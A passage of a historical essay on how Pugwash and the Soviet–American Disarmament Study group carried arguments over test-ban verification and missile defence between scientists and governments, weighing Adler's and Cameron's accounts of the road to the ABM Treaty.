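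Topchiev's handling of a paper by Leo Szilard the next year shows this balancing more clearly. Szilard, a Hungarian-born American physicist, thought that mutual deterrence could be made stable, a position close to the one Schelling was developing, whereas official Soviet policy was complete disarmament. Topchiev forwarded the paper to Khrushchev, but warned the party's Central Committee that it amounted to "a cynical price list of cities liable for mutual annihilation". He advised against printing it in the Soviet press because the editors would have to add sharp criticism, which would damage relations with a useful contact. His warning showed his loyalty, and the leadership still received the American argument.

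Soviet delegates' reports home are poor evidence of what they believed. The official statement from the Moscow conference of 1960 described the discussions as "cordial and constructive", but the delegation's internal report described arguments with the Americans from the beginning. The statement protected the conferences, and the report showed the party that its delegates had defended its line. Lüscher found little evidence about the informal conversations, where delegates might have said something else.

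The Soviet delegates were closely supervised, and the physicist Victor Weisskopf thought they always represented their government's position. He also thought this gave Western participants direct access to Soviet policymakers. American scientists could criticise their own government freely, but many had no way to reach it.

The supervision also kept the government's critics out of the Soviet group. Andrei Sakharov, the nuclear physicist who became the best-known Soviet dissident, wrote to the Pugwash conferences in 1975 and 1982, but the second letter never reached the anniversary meeting he wrote it for. *Two Letters to the Pugwash*, a 2026 conference abstract, describes the letters as a critique of both Soviet science diplomacy and the limits of the Pugwash dialogue.

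### Suspicion in the West

Many American officials doubted that such meetings could be useful. In March 1960 Rabinowitch tried to win over George Kistiakowsky, President Eisenhower's science adviser, who replied, "I am not at all sure about the value of these conferences." The British government had regarded the conferences as "communist front gatherings", and was still unsure about them in 1959.

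Senator Thomas Dodd, who chaired the Senate's Internal Security Subcommittee, made the best-known attack on Pugwash in a 1961 report. He portrayed the conferences as tools of Soviet propaganda and the American participants as dupes who could not compete with their Communist counterparts. Rubinson (2020), in *American Scientists in "Communist Conclaves"*, found that Dodd's evidence consisted of favourable coverage in left-wing publications such as the *Daily Worker*. Communists could have approved of Pugwash without controlling it.

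Dodd was right that Soviet leaders wanted propaganda, as their instructions confirm. But those instructions applied only to the Soviet delegates, and Rotblat and Rabinowitch, who did much of the organising, were not Communists. Critics on the European left suspected instead that the American government was manipulating the American group. The group spent more time discussing a rumour that it was a puppet of the Central Intelligence Agency than discussing the charge of communism.

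After John F. Kennedy was elected in November 1960, the group had access to the US government through his science adviser, Wiesner, who was a regular participant. The British government also came to value the conferences, and began trying to influence who attended and what they said. Rubinson writes that the accusations of Communist sympathies encouraged Lyndon Johnson, who became president in 1963, to cut the US government's connections with Pugwash.

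### A smaller group

At Lac Beauport in 1958, Szilard first suggested separate Soviet–American talks, in which ten to fifteen scientists would discuss disarmament unofficially. Topchiev liked the idea and took it to Khrushchev that June, with the support of the minister responsible for the Soviet nuclear programme and its scientific head, Igor Kurchatov. The party leadership agreed within weeks, but no such meeting took place that year.

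Szilard tried again in 1960, and in August Topchiev wrote that the Academy would be happy to host the Americans. The Moscow conference had already slipped from April to September, and the organisers now postponed it until after the American election. It opened on 27 November with the largest Soviet delegation so far. Wiesner and Walt Rostow, both future Kennedy advisers, attended. Afterwards, some American and Soviet delegates stayed for a bilateral meeting, the first session of what became the Soviet–American Disarmament Study group.

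Szilard was ill and handed the correspondence with Topchiev over to Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist. The Soviet report on the Moscow conference had listed Doty as one of the Americans who repeatedly provoked disputes. Topchiev died in December 1962, and the physicist Mikhail Millionshchikov took over the Soviet Pugwash group in 1964. That year Doty and Millionshchikov began regular meetings of the study group. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences sponsored the American side, with money from the Ford Foundation.

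By then Pugwash had become too large for sustained argument. Twenty-five countries had sent participants by 1962, and 223 people attended the anniversary conference in 1977. If each had spoken for ten minutes, the speeches would have taken 37 hours. Twelve people could each speak that long in two hours and spend the rest of the day questioning each other.

The bilateral group could also concentrate on the two superpowers' weapons and leave out subjects that concerned other countries. It had no public declaration to negotiate, so delegates had less reason to score points. The Vienna Declaration, by contrast, had caused long arguments, and Topchiev had reported its final wording to his superiors as a Soviet victory. The group's members could also return to an unfinished argument with the same people months later, after both sides had checked the technical claims at home.

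A drawback of the small group was that whoever chose the dozen Americans also decided which side of the American debate over missile defence the Soviet scientists would hear.

### The sealed seismic stations

Before the study group began meeting regularly, Pugwash had tested whether a technical idea could pass from scientists to heads of government. The idea concerned a nuclear test ban, which participants discussed at nine of the first eleven conferences.

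The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had stopped testing nuclear weapons in November 1958 while they negotiated a treaty, but the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961. The negotiators disagreed mainly about underground tests. Seismographs can detect these, but a small explosion can look like an earthquake, so American officials wanted the right to send inspectors to the site of a suspicious tremor. Soviet officials regarded foreign inspectors as potential spies, and the U-2 flight had strengthened that view.

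At the London conference in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists proposed placing automatic seismic stations, soon called "black boxes", on each country's territory to reduce the need for inspectors. A seal would reveal any tampering, and an international body would periodically collect the instruments and examine their records. Stations inside the Soviet Union would pick up weaker tremors than stations abroad could, without needing a resident foreign crew.

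The Soviet government took up the idea within three months. In a letter to Kennedy on 19 December, Khrushchev offered three such stations, near Kokchetav, Bodaibo and Yakutsk. He also offered to let foreign staff help deliver the sealed equipment if necessary, and to allow two or three inspections a year.

The timing is good evidence that the scientists' proposal reached the top of the Soviet government. The offer of inspections is weaker evidence of their influence, because Soviet negotiators had already offered three a year in 1960, then withdrawn that offer in 1961. Khrushchev also had a new reason to want an agreement after the Cuban Missile Crisis brought the two countries close to war in October.

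American officials thought the stations could usefully supplement inspections but not replace them. More stations would help to locate tremors and identify many of them as earthquakes, but some cases would remain doubtful. The United States wanted eight to ten inspections a year and later came down to seven, but Khrushchev would not accept more than three.

A misunderstanding made the gap harder to close. Khrushchev believed that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had told a Soviet diplomat that two to four inspections would be enough. Kennedy replied that Dean had mentioned eight to ten. Some accounts also trace the confusion to conversations between Wiesner and the Soviet geophysicist Yevgeny Fedorov, who knew each other through Pugwash. If so, the informal channel did some harm, because one side could mistake the other's suggestion for an offer. Khrushchev later complained to the American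 editor Norman Cousins, who carried messages between the two leaders, that he had persuaded his colleagues to accept three inspections and that the Americans had then asked for more.

The difference between three inspections and seven was technically small, but neither leader could easily give way. Khrushchev had to answer to officials who feared espionage, and Kennedy needed two-thirds of the Senate. According to Rubinson, most senators and witnesses at the 1963 test ban hearings assumed the Soviet Union would cheat. Some senators said that Soviet scientists had lied to Wiesner in Moscow in 1960 while their government was planning new tests. A treaty that relied on sealed boxes and three inspections would have faced even more resistance.

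Scientists may also be partly to blame. Sachse cites Rubinson's argument that scientists on both sides, including some at Pugwash, helped keep the logic of deterrence dominant and so made a comprehensive test ban impossible. Governments that rely on nuclear weapons to prevent war have a reason to keep testing them, however well seismographs can detect the tests.

In August 1963 the three governments signed a limited treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Countries could detect most such tests from outside each other's territory, so the treaty needed no inspectors or sealed stations. *Pugwash and the Bomb*, in Peace Magazine, says that governments arranged it hastily after the Cuban crisis. Wiesner wrote in 1987 that his Pugwash contacts had been very important to his work for a ban. That is a participant's own judgement, but he was advising Kennedy during the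 negotiations. Both superpowers continued testing underground, which the treaty allowed.

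## How American scientists persuaded Soviet scientists

Five months after governments signed the limited test ban, American scientists at a Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, suggested that neither superpower should build missile defences. Mikhail Millionshchikov, who led the Soviet delegation, called the idea crazy. According to one American, he had changed his mind by the end of that summer.

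### An idea from Washington

The idea was then about two years old. Jack Ruina, an electrical engineer who ran the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency, had explained the weaknesses of Nike-Zeus to President Kennedy in November 1961. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Jack Ruina, 1986*, Ruina recalled that at about that time Wiesner suggested, half in jest, asking the Soviets not to build defences so that the United States would not have to build its own. Ruina and a few Pentagon colleagues wrote a four-page paper on the idea. His superior, Harold Brown, was intrigued but did not think it would succeed.

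Most people Ruina spoke to thought an agreement was inconceivable, even if they disliked Nike-Zeus. They saw no reason for the Soviet Union to stop, since it was boasting about its own defences and seemed to be ahead. Ruina and his colleagues hoped at most for a tacit understanding in which each side held back and let the other see that it was doing so.

So the Americans already had the idea before their meetings with Soviet scientists, and the meetings gave them an audience for it.

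### Breakfast at Udaipur

In January 1964 Ruina, who had by then left the government, went to Udaipur with Carl Kaysen, until recently Kennedy's deputy national security adviser, and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann. They argued that missile defences would be expensive, speed up the arms race and make war more likely. They were not speaking for the US government, and Ruina had no idea how the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, would react.

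As Ruina remembered it, the Soviets found his talk so odd that they blamed the interpreter and asked for the proposal in writing. He and Gell-Mann wrote it out that night. After reading it, the Soviets said they could follow its "strange logic" but that it made no political sense.

In *Meeting Millionshchikov*, a reminiscence recorded in 1997, Gell-Mann described a paper by all three Americans, which they showed to the Soviets first as a courtesy. At breakfast the next morning, Millionshchikov quoted the physicist Niels Bohr, who had said that a correct theory in physics now had to be crazy, and told the Americans that their paper amply met this requirement. He said that people in Moscow recognised him and asked what Soviet scientists could do about American missiles, and that he promised them protection. The Americans tried not to laugh when he added that the Soviet government would not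 get a single vote at the next election if it adopted their idea.

These accounts differ on whether the talk or the paper came first, and Ruina remembered a friendlier response than Gell-Mann did. But Millionshchikov later confirmed that he had rejected the proposal. *U.S.-Soviet Discussions*, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' record of a meeting in Moscow in December 1967, reports him as saying that the Soviet side had opposed Ruina's proposal and had not even thought it necessary to analyse it.

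### Why the proposal sounded strange

About 27 million Soviet citizens died in the Second World War. Millionshchikov said in 1967 that memories of the destruction were too vivid for his delegation to put such a proposal to the Soviet public, "let alone to ourselves". Aleksandr Shchukin, a radio engineer and lieutenant general, told the same meeting that improving defences was perfectly moral, whatever the level of armaments, a view Brennan would have shared.

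In October 1964, General Nikolai Talensky argued in the Moscow journal *International Affairs* that relying on retaliation also meant relying on the enemy's good sense. He said a country with an effective missile defence could depend mainly on its own strength instead of the other side's goodwill.

The United States also had several times as many long-range missiles as the Soviet Union in 1964, and a ban on defensive weapons alone would have left that lead in place. Soviet diplomats insisted on reducing offensive and defensive weapons together.

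Yet the weaker missile power may have had more to gain from a ban on missile defences. Suppose the United States had 1,000 warheads and the Soviet Union 200, and that a first strike by either would destroy 90% of the other's. After an American strike, the Soviet Union would have 20 warheads left, and 20 perfect interceptors could stop them all. The Soviet Union would need 100 interceptors to stop the American warheads that survived its own first strike. But this reasoning appeals only to someone who already thinks safety depends on being able to retaliate. Soviet military planners still hoped to strike first if war seemed imminent, so they saw a defence against the surviving American missiles as a useful addition.

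American motives were suspect too. In the month of the Udaipur conference, the United States formally proposed a verified freeze on strategic missiles, including defensive ones, at the disarmament talks in Geneva. Pugwash's July newsletter described the Soviet response as lukewarm at best (Pugwash, 1964). In March the Soviet delegate had called the plan an excuse to build up medium-range and tactical weapons, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Soviet Attack On Missile Freeze Plan*. A similar suggestion from two men who had just left the Kennedy administration could easily have looked like part of the same manoeuvre.

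### "Not so crazy"

In June 1964 the study group held its first regular session in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *RG XXI-B*, a guide to the group's archive, dates it to 7–20 June and lists missile defence among the subjects. Paul Doty, the American chairman, exchanged cables with Millionshchikov to arrange it. Millionshchikov's own paper, dated 8 June, was about how best to achieve general and complete disarmament, so he was still working within official Soviet policy.

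Gell-Mann next saw Millionshchikov that summer at a physics conference in Dubna, north of Moscow. Gell-Mann told Web of Stories, an archive of recorded reminiscences, that he was sitting alone in the cafeteria when he noticed Millionshchikov going from table to table, looking for someone. Millionshchikov sat down and asked whether Gell-Mann remembered the paper on missile defence and how Millionshchikov had responded to it. Gell-Mann replied that Millionshchikov had called it completely crazy. "Well, it's not so crazy," said Millionshchikov, and left. Millionshchikov had no role at the conference, and Gell-Mann concluded that he had come only to deliver that message.

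This is the main evidence for an early change of mind, and it is one man's anecdote, told 33 years later. In *Talks about banning anti-ballistic missile systems*, Gell-Mann misdated the 1967 summit between President Johnson and the Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin to 1965. The date of the Dubna conversation is more secure, because he was puzzling at the time over a newly reported experiment on particle decay. But "not so crazy" falls well short of agreement. Gell-Mann also inferred that somebody had got the idea into the Soviet establishment. If so, Millionshchikov may have been passing on a change in official attitudes as well as his own.

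Ruina remembered a slower process. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting interview, he said the Soviets kept rejecting the idea, "but not out of hand", until about 1966 or 1967. Then the physicist Lev Artsimovich gave a talk on dangerous new weapons and included missile defences among them. Ruina took this as a sign that the Americans had got through to the Soviets. Both men could be right, since Millionshchikov may have had private doubts long before a Soviet delegate could voice them in front of colleagues.

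von Hippel (1989), in *Arms Control Physics*, names Artsimovich, the head of the Soviet fusion programme, and Millionshchikov as the two senior scientists who took up the American case. The evidence that Americans persuaded Artsimovich is much thinner, because no witness describes what he thought beforehand. Ruina considered him unusually independent for a Soviet scientist, so he may have had doubts about missile defence already.

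### What the Soviets said in December 1967

The Moscow meeting of 28–30 December 1967 provides better evidence than later memories. Millionshchikov proposed an agenda that included ways of reducing missile defences and "keeping them thin", meaning too small to stop a major attack, and said that an "absolutely thick" system was inconceivable. By Gell-Mann's account of Udaipur, he had earlier been telling worried Muscovites that Soviet science could accomplish anything. This change in what he said is strong evidence that his preferences had changed, whatever he said at Dubna.

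But Millionshchikov thought it was the Americans who had changed their position. In 1964 they had wanted to ban missile defences separately, and he was "very satisfied" that they were now willing to discuss limits on offence and defence together. The historian Vladimir Khvostov also contrasted the new American position with the one he had heard at Udaipur. Wiesner conceded that the Americans had only been starting to assess the effects of missile defence then, and accepted that the two kinds of weapon had to be considered together. The American government had by now decided to build a light defence, so the American scientists were asking how to keep defences small as well as arguing against them.

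Some Soviet participants remained unconvinced. Anatoly Blagonravov, an aerospace engineer, said everyone would welcome a perfect shield if one were possible. He accepted that defences might lead a rival to build more missiles, but thought engineers would keep improving those missiles anyway. Shchukin agreed. Both Soviet engineers rejected the kind of explanation Rathjens and Ruina had given them, that the United States was developing missiles with several warheads largely because of Soviet work on defences.

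Millionshchikov also had reason to be careful about how he described his own views, because in front of Soviet military and KGB officials it was safer to welcome an American concession than to admit that Americans had persuaded him. The National Security Archive's *Participants in the December 1967 SADS conference in Moscow* lists a colonel general from the General Staff, a first deputy defence minister and a KGB colonel among the men who sat at the back of the room.

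Soviet scientists were still using the argument in 1983, when President Reagan proposed new defences in space. In Peace Magazine's *How They Ended an Arms Race* (2025), Frank von Hippel recalls an open letter to American scientists from a group led by the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov. The group reminded the Americans that the two sides had once agreed about missile defence, and asked whether they had changed their minds. By then the argument also suited the Soviet government, which opposed Reagan's plan, so the letter is weaker evidence of what the scientists privately believed than Millionshchikov's change of position.

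### Soviet interests, repeated meetings and trust

At Pugwash and in the study group, the Americans could explain in person how missile defence might endanger Soviet lives. They could say that interceptors around Moscow would lead their own government to aim more warheads at the city. Articles in American journals mostly discussed American security, so a Soviet reader might have concluded from them that limits on defences were good for the United States and therefore probably bad for his own country. Shchukin's and Blagonravov's objections show that the argument about Soviet lives didn't persuade everyone.

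The Americans also criticised their own side. Wiesner told the Moscow meeting that he and Ruina had advised their government against building a missile defence system, and that his attack on its decision to build one had appeared in *Look* magazine. This was a good answer to any suspicion that the Americans wanted to stop only the Soviet system.

Repeated contact probably helped in 1964, when Millionshchikov had several months to think about the proposal and then about two weeks in Cambridge to discuss it. Nobody recorded which conversation changed his mind, if any single one did. Contact afterwards was less regular than the meeting "about once a year" that Ruina recalled. Doty opened the 1967 meeting by regretting that the two sides had not stayed in close touch for three years. The archive guide dates a follow-up session in Moscow to 29 March 1965, but its list of files shows the Americans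 still preparing for Moscow on 25 April.

Individual visits filled some of the gap. Millionshchikov came to Cambridge in February 1965, and Doty and the chemist Franklin Long went to Moscow that June. Brennan chaired the American committee in 1962, travelled to Moscow in September 1965 for an exchange with Millionshchikov, and talked to him again in April 1967, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences guide. These meetings gave Millionshchikov a chance to hear the opposite case from its most capable American advocate.

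There is good evidence that the scientists came to trust one another. "In this room at any rate there was trust on both sides," the geochemist Aleksandr Vinogradov said in Moscow, although he complained that governments had not carried out a single Pugwash proposal. Time reported that Millionshchikov played Frisbee at the 1969 conference in Sochi with Marshall Shulman, an American specialist on Russia who had worked with the study group since 1963.

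The scientists did not think their conversations were private. In *A meeting in Moscow*, Gell-Mann told a second-hand story about Doty and Kaysen complaining to each other in their hotel room about how bad it was. When they came down to the front desk, Vladimir Pavlichenko, the KGB man who accompanied Soviet Pugwash delegations, said he had heard they didn't like their room. The scientists could trust that their colleagues sincerely believed in the danger, but Wiesner warned the Moscow meeting that military security could not rest on trust alone.

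### Whether Soviet scientists would have changed their minds anyway

Soviet scientists could have learned of the argument without attending any of these conferences. They could read American journals, and American officials began pressing the same argument on Soviet leaders in 1967. Soviet engineers were also building a missile defence around Moscow, and could have discovered for themselves how hard it was to stop missiles that carried decoys.

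Andrei Sakharov came to oppose missile defence without taking part in Pugwash. In July 1967 he wrote to the Soviet leadership supporting a joint moratorium. His 1968 essay *Reflections on Progress, Peaceful Coexistence and Intellectual Freedom* refers readers to Garwin and Bethe's article in *Scientific American*, so the American technical case could reach a Soviet physicist in print. He seems to have felt no connection with the Pugwash group. In Russian Peace and Democracy's *Ruth Adams (Pugwash), 1995* (1995), the interviewer Metta Spencer says that he shows little awareness in his memoirs that Artsimovich and Millionshchikov had been his allies. Adams, who had worked with Pugwash, guessed that he saw it as a group that made compromises.

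There is therefore only weak evidence that Soviet scientists needed the dialogue to change their minds. The best argument that they did is that Sakharov was unusual. Matthew Evangelista, a political scientist who studied these contacts in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), argues that the Soviets who turned against missile defence outside Pugwash were exceptionally independent and critical of official policy. Millionshchikov, by contrast, was a loyal insider who had promised people in Moscow that science would protect them. He had dismissed the American proposal without analysing it, and he would probably have ignored a magazine article that said the same thing. At Udaipur, over breakfast, he had to answer the Americans who had written it, and five months later he again met Americans who held the same view. If the dialogue made a difference, it probably won over men like him a few years earlier than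 print or official talks would have.

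## How the argument won in Washington

Soviet scientists could not have secured a treaty unless the American government wanted one. At Udaipur in January 1964, Ruina and Gell-Mann proposed a ban on missile defences, but they had no official backing. Three years later President Johnson told Congress that he would seek talks with the Soviet Union on limiting such defences. Scholars disagree about how much American scientists contributed to this change and whether the presidents who adopted the scientists' policy accepted their reasons for it.

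### Adler's three stages

Emanuel Adler (1992) gives the scientists much of the credit in *The emergence of cooperation*. Adler argues that a community of American experts worked out the theory of arms control, that the US government chose their ideas as its basis for negotiation, and that the ideas then spread to the Soviet Union and shaped the ABM Treaty. The article appeared in the same journal issue as Haas's account of epistemic communities. Most earlier work had focused on international networks of experts, whereas Adler's community was national. On this view, the Americans took a finished theory to Pugwash and the study group.

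Adler's stages are invention, selection and diffusion. Invention began in the 1950s at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked for the Air Force, where Albert Wohlstetter studied how vulnerable American bombers and missiles were to attack. In 1957 the Gaither Committee reviewed the country's defences for President Eisenhower. Wiesner directed its staff, and the work convinced him that no defence effort could prevent enormous loss of life while the Soviet Union kept trying to match American efforts. The 1960 issue of Daedalus on arms control brought the new ideas together. A book version sold all 20,000 copies of its first printing, which was unheard of for such a specialised work.

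The argument's success in Washington depended on experts getting into government. Killian, Kistiakowsky, Wiesner, York and Bethe all sat on the first President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC), which Eisenhower set up after Sputnik. From 1958 the president's science adviser also sat with the secretaries of state and defence on the Committee of Principals, which coordinated arms control policy. In 1961 Kennedy created the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), whose staff had a professional interest in agreements. The argument then spread at Pugwash and in the study group.

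Experts gave the government conflicting advice. According to Daniel Wasserbly, who edits a defence magazine, Kennedy assumed that engineers would agree on whether missile defence was feasible and was surprised when they didn't. Most senior officers found the arms controllers' theory odd because it counted against defending American cities. Adler accepts that the arms controllers were themselves split into several factions, united mainly against common rivals. They therefore needed a powerful ally, and they found one in McNamara.

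### McNamara's change of view

As defence secretary from 1961, McNamara repeatedly refused the Army's requests to deploy Nike-Zeus. Spinardi (2010), in *The Rise and Fall of Safeguard*, gives three reasons why he resisted missile defence. He thought the technology was premature, thought he could save more American lives per dollar in other ways, and worried that defences would speed up the arms race. The third reason was the scientists' argument, but he could have reached the first two as a careful manager, without any theory of stability.

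That argument became more important to him over time. According to State Department historians, he at first wanted missile defence and fallout shelters to be part of any serious effort to limit the damage from a nuclear war. He gradually distanced himself from the aim of limiting damage and relied instead on "assured destruction", the ability to devastate the Soviet Union even after absorbing a first strike.

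By the end of 1966, McNamara was pressing the case with President Johnson in private. The State Department's *Draft Notes of Meeting* (1966) record a discussion in Austin, Texas, on 6 December, where the Joint Chiefs of Staff asked Johnson to defend 25 cities for $10 billion. General Wheeler said this might save 30 million to 50 million lives. McNamara replied that it was "inconceivable" that the Soviet Union would not respond. He said it would restore its ability to kill about 80 million Americans, and the United States would have to expand both its defences and its missiles. After two decades, he predicted, each country would have spent more than $30 billion without being any safer.

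McNamara also told Johnson that rejecting missile defence would be very hard politically. He estimated that 40% of Congress would support deployment, 25% would oppose it and the rest were open to persuasion. He offered as a fallback a limited system that would defend against Chinese missiles, accidental launches and small attacks, and could also protect American missile bases. Johnson kept asking for a middle course.

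On 4 January 1967 Johnson heard from his science adviser, Donald Hornig, from Hornig's three predecessors (Killian, Kistiakowsky and Wiesner), and from York. Walt Rostow's White House record, *Meeting with the President, January 4, 1967*, shows all five opposing the Chiefs' plan. Kistiakowsky said that a large system would end all hope of arms control agreements. Wiesner said that if both countries built defences, each would overbuild its missiles in response and casualties in a war would rise. He had spent much of his career working on air and missile defences, and now believed that the offence would always win.

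The scientists were less united about a thin system. Kistiakowsky expected irresistible pressure to expand it. Killian hoped it would be unnecessary but thought that committing to it might help in negotiations, and Hornig was inclined to support one for that purpose. Johnson summed up that the Chiefs wanted a full system and "the scientists say No", but that a thin one might help in talks with Moscow. McNamara called the case for a thin system "marginal" and warned that it would be almost impossible to stop once begun.

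The January meeting can't explain McNamara's position, since he had argued the same case four weeks earlier. If scientists influenced him, they probably did so in the preceding years, when Wiesner was at the White House and Brown and Ruina worked in the Pentagon. McNamara told Johnson about another source of his doubts. Soon after taking office, he had asked what share of American bombers could get through Soviet air defences, and was surprised to learn that the best estimates were 90–95%. His view that defences fail therefore came partly from the Pentagon's studies of bombers.

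In his budget message of 24 January, Johnson put off deploying a system and said he would seek talks, but he set aside about $375 million for production in case the talks failed. Kistiakowsky had suggested budgeting for some components as a bargaining tool. But McNamara had told Johnson on 23 December that the budget figures included the anti-missile missile, so the scientists probably strengthened a compromise that was already taking shape.

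### The decision of September 1967

The compromise lasted eight months. In June McNamara failed to persuade the Soviet premier, Kosygin, to limit defences, and China tested its first hydrogen bomb. Johnson feared that in the 1968 election Republicans would accuse him of allowing an "ABM gap", and Spinardi writes that Johnson overruled McNamara and pushed him towards a limited deployment.

McNamara announced the decision on missile defence in a speech in San Francisco on 18 September. Halperin (1972), in *The Decision to Deploy the ABM*, calls the speech the most puzzling event in the story. McNamara spent its first fourteen pages explaining that neither superpower had gained any security from the arms race. He then warned that a heavy missile defence system would only provoke the Soviet Union to build more missiles, through what he called the "action-reaction phenomenon". After this warning,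 he announced a light system, Sentinel, and justified it by the threat from China. Wiesner had told Johnson in January that ordinary deterrence would work against China, because 4% of America's B-52 bombers could cause at least 150 million casualties there.

Halperin, who was a deputy assistant secretary of defence at the time, writes that ACDA, the State Department and PSAC shared many of McNamara's concerns but did not play a major role in the decisions. An ACDA official recalled that the agency took no part in the senior discussions before the speech. This is a problem for Adler's account, because experts were supposed to influence policy through these offices. Halperin's own job partly resolves it. He had written *Strategy and Arms Control* with Schelling, so the community had at least one member in the defence department, which did play a major role.

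### Physicists, suburbs and the Senate

Congress had pressed for missile defence for years, and had often voted money for it that the administration left unspent. Its mood changed after the government selected fifteen areas for Sentinel sites, ten of which were major cities. Physicists campaigned in the suburbs where the interceptors would go, and the Federation of American Scientists argued that the bases would be "megaton magnets" that drew Soviet warheads towards the people living nearby. Residents also feared that the interceptors' nuclear warheads might explode by accident.

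These fears had little to do with the case that American scientists had put to Millionshchikov. A family near a proposed base could want it moved without objecting to missile defence itself. Nixon, who became president in January 1969, moved the bases. His defence secretary, Melvin Laird, halted Sentinel on 6 February. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, later explained that the halt was meant to "pull the teeth of public criticism". On 14 March Nixon announced Safeguard, which used almost the same equipment as Sentinel at up to twelve sites, beginning with missile fields in Montana and North Dakota.

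Moving the bases did not satisfy the scientists. Congressional committees had traditionally relied on government experts for advice about weapons, but from 6 March they also heard outside scientists, many of them hostile to Safeguard. All four former science advisers opposed the system, as did York, Ruina and Rathjens. Herman Kahn, the founder of the Hudson Institute, complained that the debate was one-sided because about 90% of the scientists who normally spoke in public on defence opposed ABM. The White House looked for scientists who would support its position. Kissinger sent a colleague a list of scientists who "probably" favoured ABM, under a heading that described their views as unbiased.

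In a conversation published in The Harvard Crimson in 1972 (*Presidential Advisors Why So Much Secrecy*), Kistiakowsky said that PSAC had fought similar battles with the military in its early years, but in complete secrecy. The scientists were now using their inside knowledge in public. Scientists who testify before the Senate can help deny a president money, whereas they have little recourse if they lose a private argument with him.

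The scientists narrowly failed to do that in 1969. On 10 March, one of Nixon's aides had estimated that the Senate would reject even a modified system by 58 votes to 42. After Nixon personally lobbied for months, the Senate split 50–50 on 6 August, and Vice President Spiro Agnew cast the deciding vote for Safeguard. Nixon regarded this as a great personal victory, but it also showed him how hard it would be to get money for a larger system.

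Direct evidence shows that scientists influenced at least one important senator. John Sherman Cooper, a Republican, wrote to Nixon that his proposals came from talks with scientists who wanted to protect American missiles but thought Safeguard was the wrong equipment for the job. They objected that the system would not work well, which is much easier to explain to a senator than why a working system would be dangerous.

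Government experts had reached similar conclusions. Kissinger told Nixon on 5 March 1969 that Safeguard could stop only very limited attacks on the missile fields. One Army analysis later found that Safeguard's first phase would save just 20 missiles in an all-out Soviet strike, and in 1970 Bell Laboratories, the main contractor, warned that the system's military contribution would be very slight. The outside scientists were therefore credible on the technical question, but their main contribution was to tell Congress what the administration was withholding.

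### Cameron's account of the presidents

*The Double Game*, by the historian James Cameron, covers the same events from the presidents' perspective, drawing on declassified conversations that Kennedy, Johnson and Nixon had with their closest advisers. According to a summary by the Carnegie Endowment (2018), each president struggled to reconcile his own convictions about the arms race with what the public expected of him.

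Kennedy and Johnson had more doubts about nuclear competition than they could admit in public. Cameron (2020) writes in *What History Can Teach* that by 1963 Kennedy understood that even an American first strike could not meaningfully limit the damage from Soviet retaliation. Yet he told the West German chancellor that nuclear superiority had helped him prevail in the Cuban missile crisis, and his administration defended the test ban to senators as a way to preserve that superiority. Johnson wanted to avoid an expensive race in missile defences but feared that conservatives would punish him if the United States held back alone.

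Nixon's private and public views differed in the opposite direction. He wanted to trade Safeguard for an end to the Soviet missile build-up. The backlash against the Vietnam War had spread to other military programmes, and the close Senate vote suggested that he could not count on approval for new ones. By late 1970 his efforts to end the war and open relations with China had produced little, and he needed a diplomatic success, so the White House sped up the arms talks.

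In Cameron's view, Nixon signed the agreements in 1972 because they were the best he could get after Congress had weakened his position. He shared many of his critics' doubts about them. A few weeks before signing, he wondered aloud whether Americans "give a damn anymore", and he believed that only American strength kept the world from becoming communist. But when he returned from Moscow, he told Congress that the agreements made both nations more secure and reduced the causes of fear. These statements resemble Schelling's argument, but they don't show that Schelling had persuaded him.

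### Testing the two accounts

McNamara's behaviour is the best evidence for Adler's argument. In a secret meeting at Austin, he used the scientists' reasoning to oppose the united advice of the military, though agreeing with the Chiefs would have been easier. He later told Johnson that Congress might "crucify" him for testifying against a full system. People do not usually take such risks for an argument they are using only as an excuse.

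The theory also kept its supporters in government after the change of president. In March 1969 Kissinger told Nixon that one group of Safeguard's supporters opposed any greater protection for cities, because they thought it would stimulate a costly arms race and make relations with Moscow less stable. Secretary of State William Rogers and the head of ACDA, Gerard Smith, wanted a ban on missile defences for the same reasons. So when the talks began, some officials already had a proposal they believed in.

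But Johnson's decision supports Cameron's view. He had heard his defence secretary and five distinguished scientists argue against the Chiefs' plan, yet within nine months he approved a system that most of them had advised against or accepted only reluctantly. Nixon was even less receptive. When his science adviser, Lee DuBridge, told him that Safeguard "can't really do the job", Nixon dismissed the warning, and in 1973 he disbanded PSAC.

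The Pentagon's position in the talks changed with its estimate of what Congress would fund, while Laird and his deputy, David Packard, kept the same view of missile defence. *The Purposes of Arms Control* describes how they began by wanting all twelve Safeguard sites, believing that American electronics would give the United States a lasting lead in missile defence. By autumn 1969 they doubted that Congress would pay for more than two sites, so they supported strict limits that would hold the Soviet Union to the same level. In summer 1970 the Senate seemed more willing to fund sites around missile fields, and they regretted the offer of strict limits. By 1971 the Defense Department was asking for four American sites to one Soviet site.

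Both accounts help explain Congress's resistance. Wiesner, York and others had made their main arguments by 1964, yet Congress was still voting money for missile defence in 1968. Since the arguments had hardly changed by 1969, Vietnam and the suburban protests must account for much of the difference. But a Congress tired of military spending could have attacked many other weapons. The scientists gave it detailed reasons to oppose Safeguard, and the Senate was so evenly split that even a small effect mattered. Without the scientists, the opposition would probably have fallen well short of fifty votes, though they probably could not have created it by themselves.

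Benjamin Wilson, a historian of science, questions whether the experts were independent, an assumption that makes Adler's account attractive. In an interview for the Harvard Gazette's *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren't peacemakers we thought they were* (2025), he says that leading arms controllers represented the institutions of the national security state, including weapons contractors, and always argued for more weapons research. He thinks they often used stability to justify policies they wanted for other reasons. Matias (2026), in a review that shares the title of Wilson's book, *Strange Stability*, writes that Bethe and Garwin's famous article began as a draft in favour of the system it ended up opposing, and that both men had contracts with weapons makers at the time.

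The January 1967 meeting offers some support for Wilson. York told Johnson to do nothing about deployment but to maintain a "very vigorous" research programme. However, commercial interest does not explain well why scientists opposed deployment, which would have brought contractors billions of dollars. Halperin notes that AT&T, the prime contractor, was eager for the work. Wilson's argument better explains why these scientists opposed building missile defences but not researching them.

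### What a dialogue needs at home

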